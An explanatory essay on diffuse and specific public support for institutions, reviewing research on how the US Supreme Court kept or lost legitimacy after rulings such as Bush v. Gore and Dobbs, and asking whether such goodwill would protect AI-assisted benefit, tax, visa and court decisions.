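# Would public legitimacy for AI-assisted state decisions survive unpopular outcomes?

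## What is the difference between liking a decision and accepting the institution behind it?

Public support for a government institution comes in two kinds. Specific support is satisfaction with what the institution currently does, including its particular decisions. Diffuse support is acceptance of the institution's right to decide, largely regardless of whether one likes its decisions. Someone who thinks a court got a famous case badly wrong but would oppose any move to defy the ruling has low specific support but high diffuse support. Political scientists have used this distinction to explain why courts can secure obedience to rulings that much of the public hates.

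Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a benefit, whose taxes to audit and whose visa application needs a closer look, and many of those decisions disappoint people. The goodwill that helps people accept court rulings they dislike might also help them accept these decisions. Testing this requires a clear definition of goodwill and a clear idea of what evidence would show its effect.

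### Easton's two kinds of support

The political scientist David Easton introduced the two terms in *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965) and reworked them in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). He wanted to know how political systems survive long periods of failing to give people what they want. If citizens backed a government only in return for benefits, any deep recession would put the constitution at risk. Easton proposed that people also hold a "reservoir of favorable attitudes or good will" that an institution can draw on when it does something they oppose. Goodwill is a plain name for this diffuse support.

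Specific support depends on what people think the authorities have done, so they must connect their own circumstances with somebody in office. Easton cited a 1958 study of traditional societies in which peasants preferred to blame fate or the weather. Where nobody makes the connection, rulers don't lose support because of hardship. Software could complicate the connection in a new way, because a claimant whose payment stops may blame the software, the caseworker who approved its suggestion, the agency or the minister. Whichever of them she holds responsible will lose support.

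Diffuse support depends on what an institution is or stands for. Easton divided it into trust and a belief in legitimacy, the conviction that it is right to accept and obey an authority. He also separated support for the people in office from support for the offices themselves. After Watergate, he asked whether Americans were moving from distrusting particular presidents to distrusting all presidents. He thought such a change could be traumatic for a political system.

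Researchers have long disputed how separate the two kinds of support are. An early test, *Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation*, used a two-wave survey of West Germans from 1974 to 1976 that covered both their evaluations of government performance and their attitudes to the political system. The data did not support the hypothesis that people acquire their attitude to the system early in life and that it then resists change. They fitted better with a learning hypothesis, in which satisfaction or dissatisfaction with performance affects support for the system. Diffuse support is therefore only "largely" separate from liking what an institution does, and a long enough run of bad results can wear it away.

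Acceptance of an institution, or diffuse support, is also hard to measure. In 1968 the political scientists Walter Murphy and Joseph Tanenhaus defined diffuse support for the US Supreme Court as the degree to which people think a court does its job impartially and competently. Easton remarked that, on a stricter classification, this is only a broad form of specific support, which would explain why their measure tracked people's views on policy issues so closely. Obedience is not a reliable measure either, because people may break a law they detest while fully accepting the legislature's right to pass it, and others comply because they fear the penalty. Asking whether a decision was fair, or whether respondents trust an algorithm, does not measure diffuse support. To measure it, researchers have to ask something closer to whether the institution should keep its power to decide, as surveys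 of courts do.

Specific support, diffuse support and perceived legitimacy all describe what people think. Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that an authority has the right to decide and should be obeyed. Normative legitimacy is whether the authority actually has that right, whatever the public believes. An authority can have one without the other. A regime can win devotion through propaganda, and a properly constituted court can lose the public's confidence over a false rumour. Surveys and experiments can show whether people accept AI-assisted decisions, but whether they ought to is a moral question.

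### Why courts depend on goodwill

Researchers have tested Easton's idea mainly on courts because courts have little besides public acceptance to rely on. Williams and Christiani (2023), in *Are You Talking to Me?*, trace the point to Alexander Hamilton, who argued in the eighteenth-century *Federalist* essays that the proposed Supreme Court would command neither the sword nor the purse and would have "merely judgment". A court that rules against a president or a state government cannot send soldiers or withhold a budget. It needs other officials to carry out the ruling, and they have less reason to do so if the public would approve of their refusal.

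Judges have made the same argument about themselves. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 abortion case, Justices O'Connor, Kennedy and Souter wrote that the Court cannot buy support for its decisions and can coerce obedience only to a minor degree. They said its power lies in its legitimacy, "a product of substance and perception". The phrase combines normative and perceived legitimacy, and the justices evidently thought the Court needed both. Williams and Christiani use "institutional legitimacy" and "diffuse support" interchangeably to mean the public's broad and sustained belief in the Court as an institution with the authority to make controversial decisions. Most American research on courts follows that usage.

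The argument applies only partly to the rest of the state. A tax authority can seize money, a benefits agency can stop paying it, and an immigration service can detain and deport people. None of them has to win over the loser to enforce a decision. They need goodwill for other purposes, such as honest tax returns and claimants reporting changes in their income, and they need legislators not to be under great pressure to end a programme. An agency could therefore lose most of its diffuse support and go on enforcing decisions for years, which a court would find much harder.

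### Which state decisions use AI

In an AI-assisted state decision, software scores, recommends or drafts while an official or court remains formally responsible. A fully automated decision has no human judgement in the individual case.

Agencies already make many AI-assisted decisions. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in claims for advances of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, and staff then review the flagged claims. The US Internal Revenue Service announced in 2023 that it would use AI to help choose which large partnerships to audit. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications. The software can approve the eligibility part of a routine application by itself, but only an officer can refuse an application.

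Better figures are available for courts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work. Only 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any. Linna says in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that he knows of no earlier random-sample survey of federal judges' AI use. The margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Judges keen on AI may also have been more likely to answer, or judges wary of admitting they use it less likely.

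Judges use AI in deciding cases much less than the 60% figure might suggest. Asked about particular tasks, 30% of judges reported using AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only 4.5% (five of 110) used it to inform decisions, and 1.8% (two) to make them. Another 1.8% used it to draft documents for the case file, such as orders and opinions. On the same question, 51% said they did not use AI in their work at all, although fifteen of those judges had earlier reported using one of the listed tools. Jaitley and colleagues attribute the mismatch to oversight, infrequent use or both. Legal research is a borderline case of an AI-assisted decision, because some tools only search for cases while others summarise what the cases establish, which comes close to recommending an answer. The survey covered judges' habits and opinions and did not measure either kind of public support.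 It also left out the Supreme Court, the focus of much American research on goodwill.

InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes official recommendations from July 2025 that US federal judges should not delegate core judicial functions to AI and should check everything it produces. The recommendations became public through a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, after two judges admitted that AI had been used in preparing court documents that contained errors. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text, a task far from judging. People without lawyers filed 49% of appeals there in the previous year, and the tool may well help the losing side to be heard.

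Litigants often cannot tell which of these uses were involved in their case. Judges' use of AI is rising fast in Brazil, but only 5.5% of them systematically disclose it, according to National Council of Justice figures reported by Motta (2026) in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. People who don't know that software took part will judge the court as they did before. AI can therefore affect the court's goodwill only once somebody finds out, and they may learn of a mistake at the same time.

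### What "unpopular" can mean

A benefits agency might use software to compare claims with earnings records. When a claimant takes a better job, the software flags her claim, an official checks the file, and her payment stops, as the law requires. Researchers use "outcome favourability" to mean whether a decision gives the person what they wanted. This outcome is unfavourable to the claimant, but her neighbours may think the agency did well.

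Suppose that parliament halves the income limit for a benefit and the agency applies the new limit without error. Millions of people who have never claimed benefits may be furious. They object to the policy, which the agency's software at most carries out.

In another case, the software matches a claimant to a stranger with a similar name and a good salary, the official approves the match, and the claimant loses a payment they were legally entitled to. This decision is wrong regardless of who likes it. Claimants may also welcome an error. If a similar mismatch makes a well-paid claimant look poor, she receives money she isn't legally entitled to and has no reason to complain.

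Disliking a ruling, being personally affected by a decision and seeing an institution make a mistake test goodwill in different ways, so evidence about one does not settle the others. Research on high courts mostly concerns members of the public who dislike a ruling in a case to which they were not a party. Experiments with AI more often put respondents in the place of someone affected by a decision, or describe a system that has made a mistake. Someone who accepts a ruling on religious schools that they dislike may not accept a decision that takes away the money for next month's rent. Living under law involves accepting correct decisions that are painful, but accepting mistakes can let them continue.

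### How to test whether goodwill protects a decision

Buffering is the case where an unfavourable decision reduces acceptance less among people with more prior goodwill. Researchers can test for it with a simple regression:

$$\text{Acceptance} = b_0 + b_1 U + b_2 G + b_3 (U \times G)$$

Acceptance is a score from 0 to 100 for how willing a person is to abide by the decision, whether or not they like it. *U* is 1 if the decision is unfavourable and 0 if it is favourable. *G* is 1 for people with high goodwill towards the institution and 0 for people with low goodwill. The coefficient *b*₀ is the acceptance of low-goodwill people after a favourable decision, and *b*₁ is how much their acceptance changes if the decision is unfavourable. *b*₂ is how much higher acceptance is among high-goodwill people when the decision is favourable. *b*₃ is how much less acceptance falls among high-goodwill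 people than among low-goodwill people when the decision is unfavourable. Goodwill reduces the fall only if *b*₃ is above zero.

In an invented example, low-goodwill people score 70 when they win and 40 when they lose, a fall of 30. High-goodwill people score 80 when they win and 70 when they lose, a fall of 10. So *b*₀ is 70, *b*₁ is −30, *b*₂ is 10 and *b*₃ is 20. The agency then brings in AI, and the only change is that high-goodwill people who lose now score 55.

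| Invented acceptance scores | Favourable decision | Unfavourable, official alone | Unfavourable, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low goodwill | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| High goodwill | 80 | 70 | 55 |
| Buffering (*b*₃) | | 20 | 5 |

High-goodwill people now fall by 25 points and the others by 30, so *b*₃ shrinks to 5. Most of the protection has gone, even though high-goodwill losers still score 15 points above low-goodwill losers. Comparing only the losers would overstate the protection, because high-goodwill people also score 10 points higher when they win. That 10-point head start can still matter in practice, for example if people appeal only once their acceptance drops below 50, but it does not show that goodwill reduces the effect of losing.

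AI could also make people less accepting without weakening the buffer. Suppose it lowered the scores of low-goodwill losers too, from 40 to 25. Losing would then reduce acceptance by 45 points among low-goodwill people and still by 25 among high-goodwill people, so *b*₃ would be back at 20. All losers would accept the decision 15 points less than without AI, but goodwill would protect against a loss just as much. So finding that people are less willing to accept an AI-assisted refusal than a human one does not show that goodwill fails to carry over. To show that, researchers have to vary the use of AI, the outcome and the level of goodwill in the same experiment and check whether *b*₃ differs between the AI and non-AI conditions. That difference is −15 in the table and zero in this variation.

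Such tests need a lot of data. If every combination of conditions has the same number of respondents and their answers vary equally, the margin of error around *b*₃ is twice as wide as the margin around a plain comparison of winners and losers, and the margin around the difference in *b*₃ between AI and non-AI decisions is four times as wide. A study large enough to detect that people dislike losing may be far too small to detect buffering, so a null result from a modest sample is weak evidence that goodwill has no buffering effect.

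Researchers also have to ask about goodwill before respondents learn the outcome, because losing affects the answer. Since nobody can assign goodwill at random, people who have a lot of it will differ in other ways, perhaps in income or in their past dealings with the agency, and those differences may be what softens their reaction to a loss. The coefficient *b*₃ could also be negative, because people who thought highly of an agency may feel a refusal as a betrayal and react worse than people who never expected much from it.

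## Why have courts usually kept public support after unpopular rulings?

Since the early 1990s, the American political scientists James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira have studied why people put up with courts that rule against them. Their account, known as legitimacy theory, starts from the point that courts have neither money nor soldiers. It holds that people who regard a court as legitimate presume that they ought to accept its decisions, including ones they dislike, and that they continue to regard it as legitimate only while they see judges as different from ordinary politicians. Davis and Hitt (2026) note in *Supremely Polarizing* that Easton thought satisfaction or dissatisfaction with decisions would slowly affect diffuse support, while Gibson and his colleagues have largely treated the two as independent.

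### Measuring support for a court's right to decide

Approval polls measure specific support, typically by asking whether people approve of the way the Supreme Court is handling its job, and the answers change with the news. Researchers measure diffuse support by asking whether people agree with statements about what should happen to the Court and its powers. *Has Legal Realism Damaged the Legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court?* (Gibson and Caldeira, 2011) used six such statements in interviews with a nationally representative sample of Americans in 2005 and 2006.

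| Statement, in shortened form | Replies supporting the Court |
|---|---|
| If the Court started making many decisions that most people disagree with, it might be better to abolish it | 75.6% |
| The Court should have less right to decide certain controversial issues | 49.7% |
| People can usually trust the Court to decide rightly for the country | 70.7% |
| The Court gets too mixed up in politics | 35.9% |
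| Judges who consistently decide against the majority should lose their posts | 54.9% |
| The Court is too independent and needs reining in | 59.2% |

Three-quarters of respondents opposed abolishing the Court, even though the question assumed it had made unpopular rulings. But only half opposed reducing its right to decide some controversial issues.

Two of the statements, that the Court gets too mixed up in politics and that it usually decides rightly, are less convincing measures of support because people answering them are judging the Court's performance. Easton made the same complaint about the measure Murphy and Tanenhaus used in 1968. Dropping both statements raises the average share of supportive replies only from 58% to 60%. The wording may also understate support, because some people agree with almost anything an interviewer reads out, and agreement counts against the Court on five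 of the six statements.

Researchers would have to adapt these questions carefully for a government agency. Few people would abolish the tax authority, however much they resent it, so their answers to the abolition question would reveal little about public goodwill toward it. Researchers would learn more by asking whether the agency should keep its right to decide a certain kind of case.

### How people learn to respect courts

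Gibson and Caldeira explain this loyalty with what they call positivity theory. According to the theory, people pick up the idea that courts are fair and stand apart from politics when they are young, usually long before they have an opinion about any particular ruling. The Oregon State University textbook *Public Opinion* describes these early lessons and later exposure to the Court as reinforcing each other.

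When a ruling later angers someone who learned these lessons, they see news coverage of judges in black robes, in a building that resembles a temple, where lawyers call the judges "your honor". According to the theory, these symbols remind the person of the idea that courts decide by fair procedures and that a fair decision deserves respect even from those who lose. The coverage of the ruling therefore also gives them a reason to accept it.

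The theory also holds that people credit a court for decisions they like without asking how it reached them. When they dislike a decision, they think about how the judges made it, and the presumption of fairness takes away much of the blame. Gibson, Caldeira and Baird (1998), in *On the Legitimacy of National High Courts*, found in surveys from eighteen countries that people tended to credit their high court for decisions they liked but not to penalise it for those they disliked.

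To illustrate such an imbalance with invented numbers, suppose each ruling a person likes adds two points to their support for a court and each one they dislike removes one. Someone who likes six of twelve rulings gains twelve points and loses six, so a court could disappoint everyone half the time and still become more popular with everyone. Support stays level when a person likes one ruling in three. Someone who likes only three of the twelve ends up three points down, so the imbalance would not preserve support among people who nearly always lose.

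Positivity theory predicts that people who know more about courts will support them more, and they do. Gibson and Caldeira asked people how justices get their posts, how long they serve and who has the last say on the Constitution. The number of correct answers correlated with diffuse support at 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is high for survey data. In national figures they cite for comparison, party identification and attitudes to abortion correlated with each other at only 0.20. They also cite research by John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, which found that people more aware of Congress supported it less, so familiarity does not help every institution.

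Gibson and Caldeira acknowledge that knowledge of the Court may not cause support for it, since people who already admire the Court may take more trouble to learn about it. Deliberate attempts to teach the public have had mixed results. US justices made a combined total of about 144 public appearances a year in the 2014 to 2019 terms, and often used them to present the Court as above politics. Williams and Christiani describe an experiment by Logan Strother and Colin Glennon in which such remarks raised the Court's legitimacy in general, but had no effect on respondents who disagreed with its decision, whose support the Court most needed to keep.

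Gibson and Caldeira found that public support for the Court does not depend on a belief that judges apply the law mechanically. In their survey, 65% agreed that justices have a great deal of leeway, and 57% thought that judges in many cases really decide on their personal beliefs. Only 1.9% took the mechanical view on all four questions about how judges decide. Yet a bare majority, 50.4%, rejected the description of justices as little more than politicians in robes, and support for the Court was highest among people who rejected it while accepting that political views affect rulings. The public seems to tolerate discretion if it believes that judges use it in a principled way. If so, an agency cannot count on the public accepting software simply because it looks free of discretion.

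### How support might recover after a shock

Jeffery Mondak proposed in 1992 that legitimacy is a kind of political capital. As *The Costs of Policy Legitimation* (2023) describes his theory, the Supreme Court can make people more willing to accept an unpopular ruling, but it uses up some of this capital when it does. A court that regularly ruled against majorities would then run out unless it could gain more.

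Mondak and Shannon Smithey suggested in 1997 that support recovers through what they called values-based regeneration. Gibson (2024) explains how this works in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?* A ruling shocks people and their support drops. Over the following months, they forget some of the details and their attention moves to other news. Their commitment to democratic values, such as the rule of law, has not changed. People who hold those values feel some pressure to be consistent and support the institution that upholds them, so their support drifts back to where it was.

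Gibson looked for signs of this in a February 2023 survey, after the Supreme Court's Dobbs ruling on abortion had cut diffuse support by an unusual amount. Politics, views on abortion and social background together accounted for 26% of the variation in diffuse support among the 919 people analyzed. Adding support for the rule of law, open-mindedness and a preference for liberty raised that to 44%. Support for the Court differed by 34 points on a 100-point scale between the people most and least committed to the rule of law, with other measured characteristics held equal.

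These figures are compatible with regeneration but do not establish it. If the theory is right, a shock should first weaken the link between democratic values and support for a court, and the link should then return. Testing this would require a survey that measured democratic values just after the Dobbs ruling, and Gibson knows of none. He could show only that the link was at least as strong in 2023 as in 2020. Davis and Hitt have since found in surveys that people more committed to the rule of law in the abstract supported the Court more, but people more concerned about actual recent violations by the executive supported it less. Valuing the rule of law can apparently raise or lower support for a court, depending on whether people think the court is doing its job.

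Even if lost support regenerates, it takes time. Suppose a court loses 10 points of support with each unpopular ruling and recovers half of any outstanding loss within a year. After a single ruling, the loss shrinks from 10 points to 5 and then to 2.5. If a similar ruling comes every year, the loss just after each one grows from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and levels off near 20, while the loss remaining just before the next one levels off near 10. Regeneration protects an institution best when its unpopular decisions come far apart, which is easier for a court with a few famous cases a year than for an agency that refuses people every day.

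### The disputed presidential election of 2000

In December 2000 the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Bush v. Gore* to stop Florida's recount, and George W. Bush became president. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that the clear loser was the nation's confidence in judges as impartial guardians of the law. The ruling seemed as likely as any to exhaust the goodwill of Gore's supporters toward the Court.

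In the first polls, however, most supporters of the defeated candidate, Al Gore, accepted the result. Gallup interviewed 633 adults on 13 December 2000, and Gore supporters said by 61% to 36% that they would accept Bush as the legitimate president. The margin of error for this group was six points either way. The question was about the president, so it did not measure diffuse support for the Court.

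The main evidence on diffuse support is Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2003), *The Supreme Court and the US Presidential Election of 2000*. They surveyed Americans in early 2001, soon after *Bush v. Gore*, and compared the results with surveys from 1987 and 1995. They found little or no loss of legitimacy, even among African Americans, who had strong reasons to feel aggrieved. Support rose somewhat among Republicans, whose candidate had won, and did not fall among Democrats.

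People who were loyal to the Court also thought better of the ruling, and Gibson and his colleagues concluded that loyalty shaped opinions of the ruling much more than the ruling shaped loyalty. On this account, goodwill helps the Court keep support by changing how people interpret its decisions. A Democrat with high regard for the Court would see the justices as struggling with a hard legal question, while one with low regard would see five Republican appointees helping a Republican.

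The evidence here is less secure than the headline finding. Gibson and his colleagues interviewed people only after the ruling, so they could not observe each person's earlier goodwill and had to infer whether goodwill shaped reactions to the ruling or the reverse. Their most recent comparison data were also from 1995, more than five years earlier, so support could have risen in the late 1990s and fallen in December 2000 without appearing as a loss.

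Other surveys fit this pattern. In May 2001, Ipsos-Reid (2001) found that 93% of Americans thought partisan politics influenced the Court's decisions to some degree, and 26% thought it almost always did. 5% called the Court completely independent. About a year later, a thousand people surveyed for Columbia Law School responded to a statement close to Easton's definition of diffuse support, that the Court's power to strike down unconstitutional laws was a good feature of American government even though they sometimes disliked its rulings. *Americans' Faith in the Supreme Court–and in the Constitution* (Dorf, 2002) reports that 83% agreed, including 74% of African Americans. The favourable wording probably inflated this figure, because some people tend to agree with whatever they hear, but the error would have to be very large to reverse the finding.

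### Experiments on accepting a disliked decision

Surveys taken after a famous ruling cannot separate the effect of goodwill from that of other events at the time. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005), in *Why do people accept public policies they oppose?*, therefore used an experiment within a nationally representative survey to study how willing people were to accept a policy decision they opposed. Perceived legitimacy increased acceptance, and the Supreme Court was better than Congress at turning legitimacy into acceptance. Respondents' partisanship made no difference, which puzzled the researchers, and neither did the size of the Court's majority. In a separate study, students at a Californian university were more willing to accept a ruling they disliked when it was unanimous and followed precedent.

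The comparison with Congress implies that the same level of goodwill leads to more acceptance of some institutions' decisions than of others', so the court findings may not extend to other parts of the state. A benefits agency might be as well regarded as a court, yet a smaller share of the people it turns down might accept the decision.

Gibson, Lodge and Woodson (2014), in *Losing, but Accepting*, tested the role of judicial symbols. They first measured diffuse support for the Supreme Court among American-born adults from an online panel, then asked unrelated questions. Each person next chose the most important of three issues (warrantless government monitoring of internet searches, sales tax on online purchases, and automatic citizenship for US-born children of foreigners) and gave an opinion on it. A screen then announced that the Court had decided a case on that issue. Randomly chosen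 respondents saw the screen framed by a gavel, the Court's building and the nine robed justices, while the rest saw it framed by abstract shapes. Everyone then learned that the Court had ruled against their position.

Most people resisted the decision. About 75% would support a constitutional amendment to overturn it, 69% wanted an effort to challenge it and 43% would remove the justices who had voted for it. Some of this resistance is compatible with accepting the Court's right to decide, since an amendment is a lawful way to reverse a constitutional ruling. The researchers combined the answers into an index of acceptance, which fell with the strength of people's opinions and rose with diffuse support for the Court. With other factors held constant, the Court's strongest supporters scored 38 points higher than its weakest on what amounts to a 100-point scale. Some of that gap may reflect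 similar wording, because both the acceptance index and the usual measure of diffuse support include a question about removing judges.

The gap in acceptance between losers with high and low goodwill looks like buffering, meaning that goodwill softens the effect of losing, but the experiment cannot confirm this because it included no winners. Gibson and his colleagues argue that legitimacy matters for losers, since winners accept decisions anyway. If winners with high and low goodwill accept decisions equally, the whole gap among losers is buffering. Otherwise, part of it exists because people with more goodwill accept decisions more readily even when they win.

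On average, the symbols had no effect on acceptance. They made no difference to the third of respondents who regularly heard news about the Court. Among the other two-thirds, they raised acceptance for some people and lowered it for others, and these effects cancelled out.

| Supportive replies before the ruling (out of four) | Acceptance with abstract shapes | Acceptance with judicial symbols |
|---|---|---|
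| 0 | 40 | 34 |
| 1 | 45 | 34 |
| 2 | 41 | 44 |
| 3 | 43 | 49 |
| 4 | 47 | 57 |

When the screen showed abstract shapes, people who had supported the Court most were only seven points more accepting than those who had supported it least. When it showed a gavel and robes, the gap was 23 points. The differences in the table's two middle rows could be chance, but those in the top and bottom rows are unlikely to be. The symbols seem to have brought existing attitudes to mind, good or bad. They lowered acceptance among people who gave no supportive reply or only one, who were the larger group in this less attentive part of the sample (361 people against 259). The simple form of positivity theory, in which exposure to symbols builds support, therefore needs qualifying, because a picture of the Supreme Court can strengthen resistance among people who see the law as a threat.

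Goodwill towards a court might also turn into a feeling of betrayal. Before announcing the ruling, Gibson and his co-authors asked people how warmly they felt towards the Court, which reflects specific support more than diffuse support. Among people with the same diffuse support who saw only abstract shapes, those with warmer feelings were less willing to accept the ruling, perhaps because they had expected better. The judicial symbols removed this effect. The researchers had predicted the opposite relationship and came up with the disappointment explanation afterwards, so they are less confident in it. The result does suggest that high approval can't replace diffuse support, and may even make people less willing to accept a bad decision.

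### Older courts and newer ones

If people learn loyalty early and a court gains more from pleasing decisions than it loses from displeasing ones, its goodwill should grow with age. The eighteen-country study by Gibson and colleagues included many newly created high courts, so they could compare old courts with new ones. Satisfaction with a court's output and acceptance of its right to decide were more closely correlated in countries with older courts. They think this is probably because an old court has had time to satisfy one group after another, so that a large part of the public has been pleased by at least one past decision.

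This finding is narrower than the claim that older courts have more goodwill, though it suggests how goodwill could accumulate. The researchers observed each country at roughly one moment and did not follow any court as it aged. New high courts also usually belong to new democracies, so the effect of a court's age is hard to separate from the effect of the democracy's age. Still, a court can build goodwill within decades. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court opened in 1951, and Gibson and Caldeira describe it as having just as much legitimacy as the US Supreme Court, which is more than 160 years older. However, research on South Africa's Constitutional Court, which dates from the 1990s, suggests that even people who regard a new court as legitimate do not always accept its unwelcome decisions.

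### Losing one's own case

The main weakness of all this evidence is that it concerns courts where hardly any respondent will ever appear. Gibson and Caldeira concede in a footnote that their theory rests on research into appellate courts and may apply less well, or not at all, to the lowest courts. *Homegrown Institutional Legitimacy* criticises researchers for concentrating on the Supreme Court and largely ignoring state courts, which make most of the country's judicial policy. Its national survey found that many of the factors that explain diffuse support for the Supreme Court also explain it for state courts, with important differences. The differences may not all hurt the lower courts. Williams and Christiani cite research that found people see the Supreme Court as less political than Congress but more political than a traffic court.

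People probably find it harder to accept losing their own case than a ruling they dislike in the news. The stakes are higher, and in the symbols experiment people with stronger opinions on an issue were less willing to accept defeat on it. The loser also knows more about the case. Hardly any newspaper reader can tell whether the Supreme Court has misread the Constitution, so it is easy for them to presume that the judges know best. A claimant whose payment stops because of earnings she never had can see that the decision is wrong, however much she respects the agency.

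The court research may have least to offer about the people who most often face state decisions. Gibson, Lodge and Woodson left foreign-born Americans out of their sample because judicial symbols had affected foreign-born students differently in pilot studies, so their findings may not apply to visa and asylum applicants. People who know the law mainly through police stops or benefit sanctions may resemble the respondents who became more defiant when shown the gavel and robes.

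Valerie Hoekstra came closer to studying people with something at stake by surveying residents of the communities where Supreme Court cases had started. Few were parties to the case, but the dispute was local and they had heard about it. In these communities, the outcome did affect how people rated the Court.

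## What has worn down public support for courts?

Political scientists disagree about whether unpopular rulings lower diffuse support for the US Supreme Court or only its approval ratings. Those who believed such rulings did not lower diffuse support had generally assumed that the Court was plainly conservative. If disappointing rulings reduced diffuse support, liberals should have supported the Court less than conservatives did, yet ideology seemed to make little difference. Bartels and Johnston (2013), in *On the Ideological Foundations of Supreme Court Legitimacy in the American Public*, argued that this comparison was misleading because the Court's record at the time gave people grounds to see it as conservative, moderate or even liberal.

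In a national survey, Bartels and Johnston found much less diffuse support for the Court among people who saw a wide gap between its politics and their own. They measured this gap for each person because comparing the average support of liberals and conservatives can hide the effect of disappointment. If half of each camp thinks the Court leans the other way, the two averages can be the same even if every disappointed person has lost faith in it. A single survey can't rule out that people who already distrust the Court imagine it to be further from their own views, so Bartels and Johnston also ran a survey experiment, and its results supported their account that the perceived gap reduces support.

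Johnston and a co-author tested the idea again after the Court upheld the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, in June 2012. They used a YouGov poll and divided people into thirds by political knowledge. Among people in the bottom third who knew how the Court had ruled, Democrats were 15 points less likely than Republicans to say that it was too mixed up in politics. Democrats and Republicans in that third who did not know the result gave similar answers. In the top third, Democrats were 15 points more likely than Republicans to say that the Court was too mixed up in politics. Their explanation was that people who knew little took this one ruling as a sign that the Court leaned left, while well-informed people knew that it usually leaned right.

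YouGov's only other question was whether people trust the Court to make the right decisions. Answers to both questions reflect people's views of the Court's performance, so the survey is better evidence of specific support than of diffuse support.

### Following the same people through a ruling

Christenson and Glick (2015), in *Chief Justice Roberts's Health Care Decision Disrobed*, studied the same ruling but questioned the same people before and after it. A couple of days after the decision, news organisations reported that Chief Justice John Roberts had changed his mind during the case, perhaps for strategic reasons, and had withstood heavy lobbying from conservative colleagues. The researchers showed this report to some participants, using a method they treated as equivalent to random assignment.

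People who thought the ruling had moved the Court away from their views became less supportive of the Court. Reading the report also lowered support, and the drop among people who had both experiences was larger than the two separate effects combined. Those who thought the Court had moved towards them did not seem to mind how it had reached its decision. This complicates positivity theory, because the losers did pay attention to procedure, and what they read gave them a reason to object.

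Roughly as many people raised their opinion of the Court as lowered it, so average support hardly moved. Christenson and Glick suspect that such offsetting shifts are common after famous rulings and explain why earlier researchers found legitimacy so stable. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gibson and his colleagues looked at the two parties separately after *Bush v. Gore* and found no fall in support among Democrats.

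### The case for a weak link

In 2015, Gibson and Michael Nelson responded to Bartels and Johnston by re-examining how people's ideology and their satisfaction with the Court's performance were related to their diffuse support. They found much weaker links than Bartels and Johnston had. As Davis and Hitt note, Gibson and Nelson had already written in 2014 that any direct relationship between specific and diffuse support was "at best, a small one".

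Gibson, Pereira and Ziegler (2017), in *Updating Supreme Court Legitimacy*, tested the steps that the ideological account seems to require. A person has to hear about a ruling, recognise whether it is liberal or conservative, revise their picture of the Court and compare that picture with their own views. Using a nationally representative sample, they concluded that the account does not fit how Americans think, because most know little about rulings and do not organise their opinions by ideology.

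That objection is strong for rulings that get little attention, but weaker for the few that almost everybody hears about. Davis and Hitt add that people can become dissatisfied without following cases. Someone may know only that a confirmation hearing was ugly or that their party keeps losing. They also think researchers have read too much into experiments that show people one disappointing ruling and find no change in diffuse support. Davis and Hitt would not expect one ruling to shift a lasting loyalty.

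Easton's position allows for both sets of findings. He thought support could erode slowly, but also that a sudden frustration could "so jolt the deeper loyalties" of citizens that their support fell steeply. Gibson's evidence from ordinary rulings applies to the short run. Since 2022, researchers have been able to study both a sudden shock and a long series of losses for one side.

### Dobbs and its aftermath

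In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, decided on 24 June 2022, the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion it had recognised in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. Gibson surveyed Americans in July and found that 62% disapproved of the ruling. He also repeated three of the usual questions about diffuse support, on abolishing the Court, removing judges who defy the majority and making the Court less independent, and reported the share of people who gave no supportive reply to any of them.

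| Survey | No supportive reply |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 31.5% |
| December 2020 | 31.4% |
| March 2021 | 25.5% |
| July 2022 (just after Dobbs) | 45.0% |
| February 2023 | 40.7% |

The increase is 19.5 points from March 2021, the Court's best result, but 13.5 points from July 2020. Either figure is large for an attitude that usually barely moves. In *Losing Legitimacy*, where he first published the finding, Gibson called it a "sizeable dent" in support and perhaps an unprecedented one.

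Much of the Court's lost support seems to have turned into doubt rather than hostility. In *Post-Dobbs, Supreme Court's legitimacy at risk*, an article from his university, Washington University in St. Louis, Gibson reported that support for doing away with the Court had risen by seven points to 19%, while 33% were uncertain. The remaining 48% opposed abolition, compared with about three-quarters in the 2005 survey. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys may have handled undecided people differently.

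Gibson's five surveys used separate samples, so they show how the public changed but not which people changed. For example, if 31 of every 100 respondents gave no supportive reply in 2020 and 45 did so in 2022, 14 people might have lost faith while nobody regained it, or 34 might have lost faith while 20 regained it. Opinion is much more volatile in the second case, and a researcher looking for the causes of the loss would need to know who the 34 were. Following the same people over time would settle this, but such studies are expensive and many participants drop out.

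Gibson also could not attribute the whole fall in support to Dobbs just by comparing the totals, because the surveys were sixteen months apart, in March 2021 and July 2022. In the same week as Dobbs, the Court expanded the right to carry guns in public. A draft of the abortion ruling had leaked in May 2022, so the public had already been arguing about it for weeks.

### Why the ruling mattered less while support stayed low

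Gibson also compared people's support for the Court within each survey. If Dobbs had reduced support, people who disliked the ruling should support the Court less than people who liked it, and the gap should be widest among those who knew most about the ruling. With all measures on a 100-point scale, the gap was 43 points wider among the best informed than among the least informed in July 2022, but only 15 points wider in February 2023. In the February survey, the gap was 23 points among the best informed and 8 points among the least informed, a difference small enough to be chance.

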